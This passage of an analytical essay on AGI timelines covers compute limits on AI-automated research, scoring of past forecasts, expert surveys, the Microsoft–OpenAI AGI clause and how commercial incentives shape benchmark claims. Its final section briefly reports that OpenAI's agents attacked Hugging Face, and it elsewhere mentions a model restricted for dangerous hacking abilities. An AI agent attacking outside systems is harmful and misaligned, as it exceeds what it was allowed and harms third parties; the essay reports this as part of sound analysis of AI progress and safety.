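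A shortage of compute can also make good algorithms less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, a model's capability is *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is its training compute. If *T* is 10, capability can't exceed 100, even if agents raise *A* to a million.

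Politics and safety measures may also limit the supply of compute. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In August OpenAI restricted research with Astra because it might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the share of chips going to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore redirect research more than they slow it.

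### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues give a rough answer by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. With steady growth, the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β, so they set λ/β at 1. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency raised research effort by more than 1%. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold.

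They then compare this threshold with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If research effort had quadrupled since then, as Anthropic staff estimates might suggest, it would have grown by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. In the equation, a 1% gain in efficiency would then raise effort by only about 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Kwa's calculation implies an overall gain of about 1.8 times, which would be less than 4% per point.

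This is decent evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration by the middle of 2026, but other reasonable inputs would change the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold should be higher.

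The effect per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight index points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR note on the paper, two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data from the laboratories would help, particularly on their spending on researchers, experiments and agents, and on how many technical advances come from AI.

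### Could agents invent what they lack?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop short of AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that agents need to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. Agents might make training a thousand times cheaper and still produce models that can't tell a good business plan from a bad one. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but that is weak evidence about whether it will ever reach the high ones.

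The strongest sceptics whom Sarma and colleagues describe doubt that agents can make the conceptual leaps AGI requires. If AGI requires a new architecture, agents built on the old one may be unable to invent it. This doubt is worth taking seriously because agents improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. A new architecture's advantage may appear only in a large training run, so agents will get far less practice at inventing architectures than at speeding up code.

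A system doesn't need an ability in order to invent something that has it. The people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol. An agent that forgets everything between jobs could likewise discover a method of continual learning, though it would need good notes to keep a project going for months. Some important discoveries have also come more from careful comparison than from a conceptual leap. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, for example, corrected the scaling laws by training hundreds of models and finding a flaw in earlier measurements. The correction changed how the field built models, and agents are getting better at this sort of work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow agents could also come across broader advances while trying to raise benchmark scores, such as a way to learn from few examples while in use.

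People can also supply the idea. Suppose researchers have 200 plausible ideas for a new architecture, only one of which works, and can test ten a year. Finding it could take them 20 years. If agents made the whole process 1.8 times faster, it would take at most about 11. The objection is therefore strong against a plan to leave everything to agents, but much weaker against a plan to use them to test researchers' ideas.

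Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They would reconsider long timelines if more than half of that research were automated, but even that would not answer the objection. If the missing idea depends on the 5% of research that only people can do, agents could take over the other 95% and the laboratory would still need a person to think of it.

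## How have past predictions turned out?

If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, any date for its arrival rests largely on judgement, and past judgements are hard to score. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Gary Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But Hinton's prediction was about performance, and a network could read scans better than any doctor without replacing radiologists.

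Scoring a prediction fairly requires knowing the original claim, its deadline and its measure. It also matters whether the outcome is evidence about a route to AGI or only about performance on one test. The table applies these criteria to five optimistic predictions, then five sceptical or cautious ones.

| Prediction | Deadline | Measure | Outcome | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | None given | Mostly wrong | AGI, vaguely |
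| Dario Amodei, 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None that binds | His own description of powerful AI | Unresolved | A route |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Share of code | Wrong | Coding only |
| A common hope: GPT-5 will be as big a leap as GPT-4 | Its release, August 2025 | None agreed | Impossible to score | Scaling, loosely |
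| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Benchmark score | Wrong (74.5%) | A benchmark only |
| Marcus, 2022: "we may already be running into scaling limits" | None | None given | Wrong if it meant a general stall; unresolved for scale alone | Scaling |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will do more than four of ten varied tasks | End of 2025 | A published task list | Apparently right | Breadth |
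| Yann LeCun, February 2025: no human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" | None | None given | Unresolved | A route |
| Median expert on a panel, December 2025: best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | End of 2026 | Benchmark score | Too low (at least 33%) | A benchmark only |
| A sceptical blogger, 2025: AI "still not meaningfully self-improving" | End of 2027 | None given | Unresolved | A route |

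Most of the predictions that can be checked concern a single benchmark or one kind of work. Predictions about AGI itself, from sceptics and optimists alike, tend to lack a measure, a deadline or both.

### Claims that can hardly fail

Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei's "as early as 2026" as a statement about AGI. His own term was "powerful AI", and he added that it might take much longer. He said "could", so his statement won't be proved wrong if 2026 ends without powerful AI. A probability would have made it more useful. Aidan McLau gave one, a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, marks his prediction false. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on 40% of the predictions they give a 60% chance, so one miss is little evidence about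 McLau's judgement.

Amodei's forecast about code did have a deadline, but he didn't specify whose code. It was clearly wrong for programmers in general. He was right that the share would rise, but his date was too early even for Anthropic, which reported a share of "more than 80%" for May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

Whether GPT-5 disappointed people depended on what they compared it with. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous year. It was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

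Marcus's essay is harder to judge. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and named reasoning and common sense among the areas where larger models had begun to falter. As a forecast that progress would soon stall, this was wrong. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The essay does make that argument, but it also suggests that the limits were close, which his later description leaves out. Epoch AI's figures give him some support. Models without reasoning training have kept improving, but by only 6 points a year, less than half the rate of the leading models.

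His prediction about the ten tasks was better because he fixed the list, the number and the date. *2025 in AI predictions* records it, and nobody publicly demonstrated a system that proved him wrong in time. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the source of the last row in the table, also has a date. Its author wanted to be able to claim success at Christmas 2027, but people may disagree about the result because the prediction uses the word "meaningfully".

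### Five problems out of fifteen

The panel forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the institute asked AI scientists, economists and others, including superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record), to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

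A reader's comment on the article makes the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks less dramatic. The set had 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so they were too pessimistic by about three problems. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run can raise the result.

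Forecasters have not consistently underestimated or overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts in a separate survey about 2025 were close to the results on most benchmarks, but about 20 points too low on a hacking test. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the same respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

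### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. It had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points from 72%, but they rose only 2.5, about 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Averaged by category, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives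 75%, but this gives compute more weight because seven of the 15 predictions are about it.

The group then used this pace to estimate dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the later stages, which nobody has observed, will be delayed in the same proportion as the early ones. The group expects growth in chips and staff to slow, so its adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

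Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They acknowledge clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, security at the leading American companies was weaker than in the scenario, and their chosen survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. Their self-assessment is more candid than most forecasters', but they still chose which predictions to count.

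Their new forecast also leaves plenty of room for judgement. They want to know when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. One method takes the amount by which AI now speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and doubles the remainder at regular intervals until the total speedup reaches about 20:

| Speedup now | Doubling time | Time to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
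| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | 33 months |

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from this method, one based on time horizons and one based on revenue, which he finds somewhat encouraging. But he guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

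### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to over 90%

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize released the set in March 2025 and tried to leave out puzzles that a brute-force search through simple programs could solve. Many of the puzzles combine several rules, or use a rule that changes with the context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The set was supposed to resist current methods because a model could not rely on remembered patterns, and ARC Prize argued that scaling up would not be enough.

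In May 2025 leading models scored about 3% on ARC Prize's benchmark. Versions of GPT-5 reached about 10% and 18% later that year, and in 2026 the best scores passed 90%. ARC Prize had set no deadline, so it made no formal prediction that these scores could refute, but anyone who took the 3% as a sign of a lasting barrier was proved wrong within about a year.

One of at least three possible explanations for the rise is that models were trained on millions of similar puzzles, as ARC Prize believes. If that was the main cause, the gain should shrink when the format changes. The best score on the new ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026 was only 0.50%, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the software around the models in that test turned out to have greatly reduced their performance.

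Reinforcement learning may also have made models better at reasoning in general. If so, scores on unrelated hard problems should have risen over the same period, and scores on research mathematics problems did rise.

The third possibility is that developers used more computation on each puzzle. Repeated attempts help here, as they do with code, because a system can check each guess against the example pairs before it answers. If every wrong rule fails on at least one example, a model that finds the right rule in 5% of its attempts would solve the puzzle 92% of the time with 50 independent attempts.

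All three probably contributed, but the scores alone don't show how much each did. A laboratory could find out by testing its models from 2025 and 2026 on a new kind of puzzle with the same budget. The result refutes the claim that systems built around large language models could not solve such puzzles. Whether it refutes the claim about scaling is much less clear, because developers changed their training methods as well as their budgets.

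### What experts believe

Sceptics often cite a survey in AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those who answered a question about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents in total, of whom about two thirds were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on embodied AI, for example, so the AGI figure probably comes from a smaller, self-selected group.

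The question had no deadline, and "current approaches" covers more than language models. It is also unclear whether someone answering in early 2025 would have counted the large-scale reinforcement learning that followed as a current approach. If it leads to AGI, a respondent who said "unlikely" could reasonably argue that the question didn't cover it. The answer to another question looks more doubtful now. Nearly 62% of those who answered that question thought human-level reasoning would require techniques that were at least half symbolic, but language models have since reached olympiad standard in mathematics while working in ordinary language.

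In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert apparently thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. These dates are consistent with the AAAI result, since a person can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2050.

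The panel may be too cautious about timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, that will have happened about 14 years before that date. The median does not show disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty, which each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

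Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute had to rephrase one result after critics noticed that it had asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as rapid. The average answer was 23%, but that is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, since an expert who was certain that progress would be slower might still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move forecast AGI dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same, and that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years closer between two rounds a year apart. Both shifts are much larger than the three-year gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

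### Why a good record isn't enough

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of his later co-authors, jokes that he got everything right and then lists exceptions, including that AI beat people at the game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected and that the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. The forecast was impressive, but if 200 people write such forecasts and each has a 5% chance of doing well by luck, about ten will do well, and readers will pay the most attention to those ten people's next forecasts.

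Hindsight adds to the problem, because once models do well on a benchmark, people can easily remember the result as inevitable or the test as never having been important. Writing down a numerical prediction beforehand makes both reactions harder to sustain.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a longer record, a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years from when the prediction was made. They explain these results partly by noting that people develop good judgment through frequent, quick feedback, which AGI forecasts don't provide. Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Forecasters can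 build a calibration record on hundreds of benchmark questions, but they can't do the same for the arrival of AGI, because it will happen at most once.

Skill at benchmark questions may not carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and the start-up Mechanize disagree about AGI dates largely because they differ on how much benchmarks mean, not on how fast scores will rise. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another by 2045, and the first gives a particular benchmark result an 80% chance while the second gives it 70%. If the result occurs, someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the first only from 50% to about 53%.

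A forecast can also get most of its parts right and still fail. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on the first two, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 243 instead of 3.7, so checking only her spending and price forecasts would have missed a 65-fold error in the total.

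## How do commercial incentives shape the claims?

Forecasts of AGI rest largely on judgement, and many forecasters gain money, staff or readers if people believe them. For almost seven years, one contract gave two large companies a direct financial interest in whether AGI existed.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. The programmer Willison (2026) traces the wording from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, OpenAI's non-profit board had the authority to decide when AGI had arrived.

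Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but a clause in their contract allowed OpenAI to end Microsoft's access to its most valuable technology just by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, but using it was risky because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

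OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test, under which AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system could pass a profit test by being extremely good at selling advertising, and a system that matched people at every mental task could fail it if competitors offered something similar for less. But the test protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not easily meet it by announcing a breakthrough. The companies could still disagree about whether a system was "able to generate" profits it had not yet earned.

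The companies rewrote the agreement twice more. The table shows the terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced. It also includes a detail about Microsoft's payments, taken from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, then an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments and rights no longer depend on it |
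| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access for developers | Microsoft's cloud only, until AGI | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models | None |

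OpenAI's October announcement did not name the members of the panel that would decide whether AGI existed, or the standard they would apply. A decision that it did exist would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. If made before 2030, it would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to expire that year anyway. If OpenAI paid 20% of its revenue, ending the payments a year early would have saved it about $4 billion, based on the roughly $20 billion of annualised revenue it reached in 2025.

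The clause ended because of a dispute over cloud services, not because anyone had settled whether AGI existed. According to The Information, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. Microsoft gave up exclusivity for income that no declaration of AGI could stop. OpenAI gained more places to sell its models and a limit on its payments, but gave up the chance to end those payments early.

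The change also made it easier for OpenAI to claim AGI. Under the October terms, a panel would have reviewed a formal declaration and might have rejected it. Since April, OpenAI has been able to make the same claim without anyone having to check it.

### What OpenAI's leaders said

Altman's best-known recent remark about AGI comes from the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch. Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". But in the same conversation he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that announcing its arrival would have no significance.

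Brockman made the remark about the contract at the press briefing on 3 September. Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack originally reported it, and Siegler (2026) reproduces the passage in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, in Lardinois's paraphrase, that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Lardinois directly quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The accounts of the briefing by Fried and by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, do not include the remark about the contract.

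Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. That may be right, but his remark also correctly answered the question. It shows that Brockman knew the contract no longer mattered, but not that he would have spoken differently if it had.

Altman already doubted the term "AGI" while the clause was in force, so the clause's removal cannot explain his doubts. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and "not a super useful term" that August, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). But he also wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. Brockman has been more consistent. In *OpenAI President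 Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI".

A vague term lets a company benefit from the excitement around AGI without making any claim that a test could contradict, whether or not its leaders intend this.

### Investors, chips, staff and rules

Investors pay for what a company might become. Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI has a 5% chance of building AGI first and being worth $10 trillion as a result. That possibility adds $500 billion to what the investor thinks the company is worth, and raising the chance to 6% adds another $100 billion. A claim can therefore be very valuable even if it changes investors' minds only slightly.

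Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term. But he told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the "AGI era" line came ahead of the planned listing, when cheaper Chinese models were affecting arguments about how much OpenAI and Anthropic were worth. This timing is well documented, but a commercial motive can only be inferred from it. Executives also tend to make large claims at a launch because they have just seen what the new model can do.

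Jensen Huang had a different commercial interest when he posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and many of its competitors, so it benefits from demand for AI whichever developer succeeds. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says the post sounded more like marketing than measurement, and quotes Gary Marcus calling it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

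The investor Marc Andreessen had declared earlier in the year that AGI had been reached. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports his reason: "99% of the time", AI gave him better answers than almost any expert he could consult. His firm has invested in OpenAI and also in World Labs, which is betting on a different kind of model, so he gains from enthusiasm about AI in general, not only from the success of language models.

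The goal of building AGI also helps companies recruit. In the Bloomberg interview, excerpted in pixelsham's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, Altman says OpenAI's early pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He says the idea was so heretical that it put off 99% of people and left the most original thinkers. This is Altman's own account, and founders are not the most reliable judges of why their companies succeeded.

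Regulation gives developers reasons both to make strong claims about their models and to avoid them. A developer that describes its models as nearly superhuman gives governments a reason to restrict them, but strict rules can hurt its smaller competitors more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and half for one earning $40 million. A large developer may therefore lose less from strict rules than it appears to, and its support for them doesn't clearly prove either public spirit or self-interest.

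### Rivals and critics

Companies that think language models are not enough have incentives too. AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised about a billion dollars in early 2026. Their investors need to believe that language models lack something important, because otherwise OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have far more money, would probably reach AGI first. Ilya Sutskever's argument that the field is returning to an age of research also suits Safe Superintelligence, which cannot spend as much on computing as the largest developers.

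Checking when someone first held a view can help show whether a commercial incentive produced it. In May 2025, while Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on large language models, he was already saying that scaling up such models would not lead to human-level AI. His opinion therefore can't have come from the need to raise money for AMI Labs, though that need now gives him a reason not to change it.

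Commentators depend on their audiences. Marcus writes largely for people who expect him to doubt language models, and he might lose some of them if he said he had been wrong. Writers who expect AGI soon would disappoint their readers and donors by concluding the opposite. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten tasks. The charge is weak because Marcus and Miles Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra.

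### How interests reach the published numbers

Benchmarks should make a speaker's interests less important, but developers often pay for the tests or choose which results to publish.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing the funding. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models, and Epoch disclosed the funding the same day. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's announcement. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

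When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more inference compute, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But customers did get a weaker system than the one OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, according to a note from Epoch reported on the software company Vellum's blog. That access cannot explain much of Astra's score. Astra missed only about one of the 43 hardest problems, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI could not see. Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 78% and 88% by OpenAI's own figures, although Anthropic has no such access.

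Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a clearer case of a company publishing a score for something other than its product. Meta said its Maverick model was rated 1,417 on LM Arena, second only to a Google model. On that site, people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. But Meta had submitted an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which it mentioned in small print and did not release. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

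LM Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training on test questions. LeCun later said Meta had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). He was running a rival by then, but as Meta's former chief AI scientist he was also well placed to know.

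*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LM Arena before the release. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Suppose the versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of 10 points:

| Versions tested | Average lead of the best version, from luck alone |
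|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

New votes on the winning version would remove this lead. But if the versions really differ, private testing also helps the developer find one that voters prefer, and that advantage would remain after the new votes.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30%. They fine-tuned a small model with and without data from the site, and its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training examples. LM Arena replied that the study contained factual errors, that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several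 of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LM Arena needs developers to keep submitting models.

Changing how models are prompted can reverse their ranking, even when the models themselves stay the same. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini's score came from sampling 32 chains of reasoning per question, while GPT-4's came from a single answer after five worked examples. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models were given five examples, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both used 32 samples. Google's technical report included all four figures, but its headline comparison used the pair most favorable to Gemini.

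A similar question arose when OpenAI changed several scores during Astra's launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement:

| Score | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
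| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable on FrontierMath grew from about 10 points to 20 within hours, then fell to about 15. The 10-point drop in Fable's score was a difference of about four problems out of 43. OpenAI said most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured its competitors, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes were unsurprising, but that companies should explain what had changed. The evidence for poor documentation is much stronger than the evidence for deliberate manipulation.

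OpenAI does state that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it is again choosing the best of several results. This may explain why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft to more than 99.9% in the live version. The two scores are close to ARC Prize's results for Astra at maximum and high effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised a more serious problem with the hallucination test. OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the test, so outsiders cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is large or just noise.

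A company can also leave a result out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The omission is noticeable because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by such work. But OpenAI was replacing the test with a newer version, so a bad score is only one possible explanation.

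### What investors can sue over

American law prohibits companies from misleading investors about important facts, including by omitting information that would change the meaning of their statements. On 18 March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data and machine learning to predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it lacked the abilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

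In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million, with defrauding investors. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

Both cases concerned what a product could do at the time, which investigators could check. "Welcome to the AGI era" would be much harder to challenge, because American courts generally treat vague enthusiasm as puffery that no reasonable investor relies on. An opinion can be misleading if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out important facts about what they know, but it isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong.

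A 1995 law gives extra protection to listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so OpenAI would have to be more careful in a prospectus than its president was in a press briefing. The law is therefore better at discouraging false numbers than inflated language, and it gives a cautious company a reason to keep its claims about AGI vague.

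### Evidence that isn't good for business

OpenAI has also done things that a company interested only in publicity would probably avoid. It delayed Astra to add safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* reports that OpenAI also slowed parts of its research and postponed a major reinforcement-learning run. Axios (2026) reports that Altman expects progress on safety to determine the company's pace from now on.

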